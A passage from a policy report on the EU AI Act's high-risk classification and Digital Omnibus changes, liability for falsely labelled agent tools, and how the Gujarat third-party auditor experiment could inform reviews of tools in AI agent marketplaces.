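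Most systems that count as high-risk under Annex III won't face an outside audit either. Outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems on the list, such as those that recognise faces. Providers of the other systems choose their own category and check their own compliance.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, kept the exemption and the duty to register. It removed two items that the original Act required on the registration form: a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the EU countries where the system was available.

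| Duty of a provider that exempts its own system | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Document the assessment before launch | Yes | Yes |
| Give the assessment to national authorities on request | Yes | Yes |
| Register the system and the condition it relies on | Yes | Yes |
| Register a short summary of the reasons | Yes | No |
| Register the countries where the system is available | Yes | No |

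The European Parliament and Council justify the shorter form as a way to reduce costs. It probably saves little, since the provider still has to write the full assessment that the summary would be based on. Outsiders lose more, because a journalist or a competitor can look up which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied. OpenAI made a similar choice when it stopped requiring authors to justify their annotations.

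National authorities can still investigate, and a provider they find to have misclassified a system to avoid the rules faces a fine. For breaches of most duties under the Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, and since the Omnibus for somewhat larger ones too, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with €500,000 in turnover could pay at most €15,000. Linking the fine to turnover deters large companies more than a fixed penalty would.

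None of this has been tested in practice. The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so providers don't yet have to document these assessments.

### When an agent gains tools after launch

A provider classifies its system before launch, but an agent can gain tools at any time. Suppose a company sells a general office agent, and a customer later connects a tool called `rank_applicants` and uses the agent for recruitment. Under Article 25, the customer would take on the provider's duties for high-risk systems, because it changed the agent's purpose in a way that made it high-risk.

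That rule works when someone deliberately chooses a new purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, describes less clear cases. In one, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and people in the personnel department start using it to compare candidates. In another, the provider adds tool use and planning to a general-purpose system, which then carries out high-risk activities that nobody specifically deployed it for. CERRE concludes that Article 25 doesn't suit such systems well and that companies may need more guidance. Apple and Microsoft, which were among the members that supported the work, would benefit from a narrow reading of the rule, but the problem is real.

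Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses. An agent sold on its ability to connect to any tool could therefore be high-risk from the start. But the draft's general principles don't specify when connecting a new tool requires a new assessment. The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

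For systems that are already high-risk, the Act's "substantial modification" test compares a change with what the provider's first assessment anticipated. A provider could benefit from this by listing the kinds of tools it expects customers to connect, such as calendars and document search, and assessing the agent with those. Adding a payment tool would then clearly be a change from what was assessed. General-purpose agents outside the high-risk category have no such assessment.

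The test also works poorly when the change happens in another system that the first one relies on. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the first one's ratings to set its alarm thresholds. A routine update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because their developer tested them with the old ratings. Neither provider has made a substantial modification. Similarly, an update to one of an agent's tools could change what the agent does with its other tools.

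The high-risk rules will cover most systems launched before December 2027 only if their designs change significantly after that date. The amended text doesn't specify whether giving an agent a new set of tools counts as a design change, and providers of older agents will have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

### Who pays for a wrong label

Suppose an author labels the tool `delete_file` as read-only, a marketplace lists it, a deployer connects it, and a host skips the approval prompt because of the label. The agent then deletes someone's files. All four parties contributed to the loss. No law deals specifically with tool labels, so general rules on products, contracts and negligence determine who pays.

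In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes labelling relevant to whether a product is defective. A person who lost family photos could claim against a company that sold the tool, but a business that lost customer records could not, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The business would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many volunteer authors.

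A host's maker could be liable for the host's design. If the host relied on an untrusted server's label, a victim could argue that the host was defective because it broke MCP's rule on such servers. The maker might reply that the user chose to install the server.

Deployers usually can't avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming the tool's label either, although it might recover some of the damages from the author.

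Marketplaces are harder to hold liable. In 2020, a California appeal court held that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery that another company had sold through its site, but Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. A directory that lists a free tool does much less. A marketplace that presents a tool as "Verified" might take on more responsibility, which gives it a reason to describe precisely what it checked.

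| Party | Basis for a claim | Main difficulty for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The tool was defective or its label was false | The author may be anonymous, unable to pay or exempt |
| Deployer | Its service harmed a customer | The contract may limit what the customer can recover |
| Host maker | Its product relied on an untrusted label | The user chose the server and perhaps the approval settings |
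| Marketplace | It presented the tool as checked, or took part in the sale | It may only have listed the tool |

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would help a stranger who receives a harmful email from an agent. But the model's developer would have to pay even if a tool's author caused the accident by labeling the tool falsely. The developer could respond by refusing to trust unchecked labels, or by requiring marketplaces and tool authors to share the cost.

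The draft may not help the agent's own user, who might not count as a third party. It is also unclear whether a deletion counts as "unintended" when the user has told the host to allow every read-only tool. A simple file-deletion tool contains no AI, so a law aimed at AI developers might not cover its author.

The AI Act addresses suppliers more directly, but only for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system and a company that supplies tools for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Omnibus lets authorities fine companies that breach this duty. The agreement could require accurate annotations and notice of every update. Suppliers that make their tools public under a free and open-source licence are exempt here too.

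If several companies are liable under the EU's product rules, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Victims will tend to choose the one with the most money, which will often be the host's maker. This encourages host makers to check labels, even if they can never find the author. It could also lead them to accept tools only from large suppliers that can repay them.

### The Gujarat experiment

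Auditors can find a false risk label before it leads to harm, whereas lawsuits come afterward. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way around this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in its air and water, and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

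The experiment covered 473 factories over 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half in a reformed system with four features:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
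4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant, and divided it by the normal spread of readings for that pollutant. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, then combined them:

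Δ = ½ (Δ_water + Δ_air)

An auditor whose readings all matched the repeat readings would score 0, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

#### Effects on the reports

The old system produced mostly useless reports. Auditors reported only 7% of factories over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

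| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reforms therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some suspicious clustering remained. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the reformed one, so better auditors joining that system can't explain the drop. Reported pollution also rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues introduced it for all the reformed audits at once, so the evidence for the bonus alone is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

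#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system than under the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system contributed to the result, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

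The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Honest reports changed behaviour only where factories expected the regulator to act on them, and its penalties depended on how far a factory exceeded the limit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

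Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. The cost figure leaves out some of what factories spent on reducing pollution. The experiment also can't show which of the four features mattered most, or whether the auditors and the people checking them would have begun to collude after more than two years.

### What could carry over to tool review

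A marketplace could easily copy random assignment and central payment. When a tool needs an outside review, the marketplace could charge a fixed fee, pay it into a common fund and choose the reviewer by lot. The tool's author then couldn't look for a lenient reviewer, and a reviewer wouldn't lose business by reporting a false label. Paid security assessments like those Google requires could work this way too. The marketplace would still benefit from a large catalogue, so someone else should probably run the fund.

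Repeat checks might work even better for software than for factories. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading can differ from the one taken later to check it. Two reviewers who run the same version of `delete_file` on the same test files should get the same result. A tool that runs on its author's server loses this advantage, because the code can change between the two tests.

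Correcting a label is also simpler than cleaning up a factory. Gujarat's regulator had to persuade factories to install equipment or change how they worked. A marketplace that finds a false read-only label can correct it directly, and any host that uses the marketplace's labels can then start asking for approval.

The number of tools is the biggest obstacle to copying the full system. Gujarat's regulator oversaw about 20,000 factories, and only a small share needed these audits. Auditing each of the roughly 64,000 public action tools in Stein's count once, at $900 each, would cost about $58 million. A software review might cost much less than three visits to a factory, but many tools would soon be updated and need another review.

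Random checks are more realistic than full audits. In the earlier example of an author's incentives, a false label stopped being profitable once the monthly chance of discovery exceeded 5%. Checking 5% of those 64,000 tools each month would take 3,200 reviews, or about 20 full-time reviewers if each review takes an hour. If reviewers miss half of the false labels, the marketplace would need about 40 to keep the same chance of discovery. A large AI company could afford this, but the checks wouldn't deter authors who can easily republish under a new name.

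AI reviewers could make the first round cheaper, and people could repeat a random sample of the reviews. Choosing an AI reviewer at random would help only if the candidates differ. Two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same things, so their agreement would be poor evidence that a label is right. Reviewers should also lose pay for rating harmless tools as dangerous, so the bonus doesn't reward excessive caution.

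Yearly audits would not suit tools that change every week. It would be better for auditors to check a new version when the tool's effects change, and to test other tools at random, without warning. These surprise tests should use the version that agents are currently running, not the one the author submitted for approval.

### The case against mandatory review

A legal duty to have every tool reviewed would mostly affect harmless tools. The results of Shi and colleagues imply that at most about 7% of the tools they examined had descriptions that hid a risk. Reviewing them all would therefore delay at least 13 other tools for each one whose description hid a risk. If each review took two weeks, the delays to those 13 tools would total 26 weeks. Security fixes would wait too, unless the rules let developers publish them before review.

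As with app stores, a fixed fee is hardest on small developers. At $900 each, reviews for a tool with monthly updates would cost $10,800 a year, which few volunteers would pay. Users would then have fewer tools to choose from, and large suppliers would face less competition.

The EU's experience gives this argument some support. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made complying with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules and lets smaller companies use a simpler form for technical documents and meet quality-management requirements in a simpler way. It also weakens a duty to train staff, partly because of the cost to small firms. If lawmakers required reviews of agent tools before agreed tests and enough reviewers existed, they would probably have to postpone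 that requirement too.

But the Omnibus is limited evidence about tools, because it concerns whole AI systems and lawmakers relied partly on consultations with companies that would save money under lighter rules. Nobody has measured how many useful tools or how much harm a mandatory review would prevent.

Exempting small or unpaid authors would reduce the burden but leave a large gap. A free tool can delete as many files as an expensive one, and an attacker can give a tool away. Basing the exemption on what the tool can do would be better. An automated scan could clear a calculator that has no access to files or the internet, while a payment tool would need a full review no matter who wrote it.

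The law also needn't keep a tool off the market while it is being reviewed. Until the review is complete, hosts could let people use the tool but ask for approval before each call. This is a minor nuisance for a tool that someone uses twice a day, but it is nearly the same as a ban for one that is supposed to work overnight with nobody watching.
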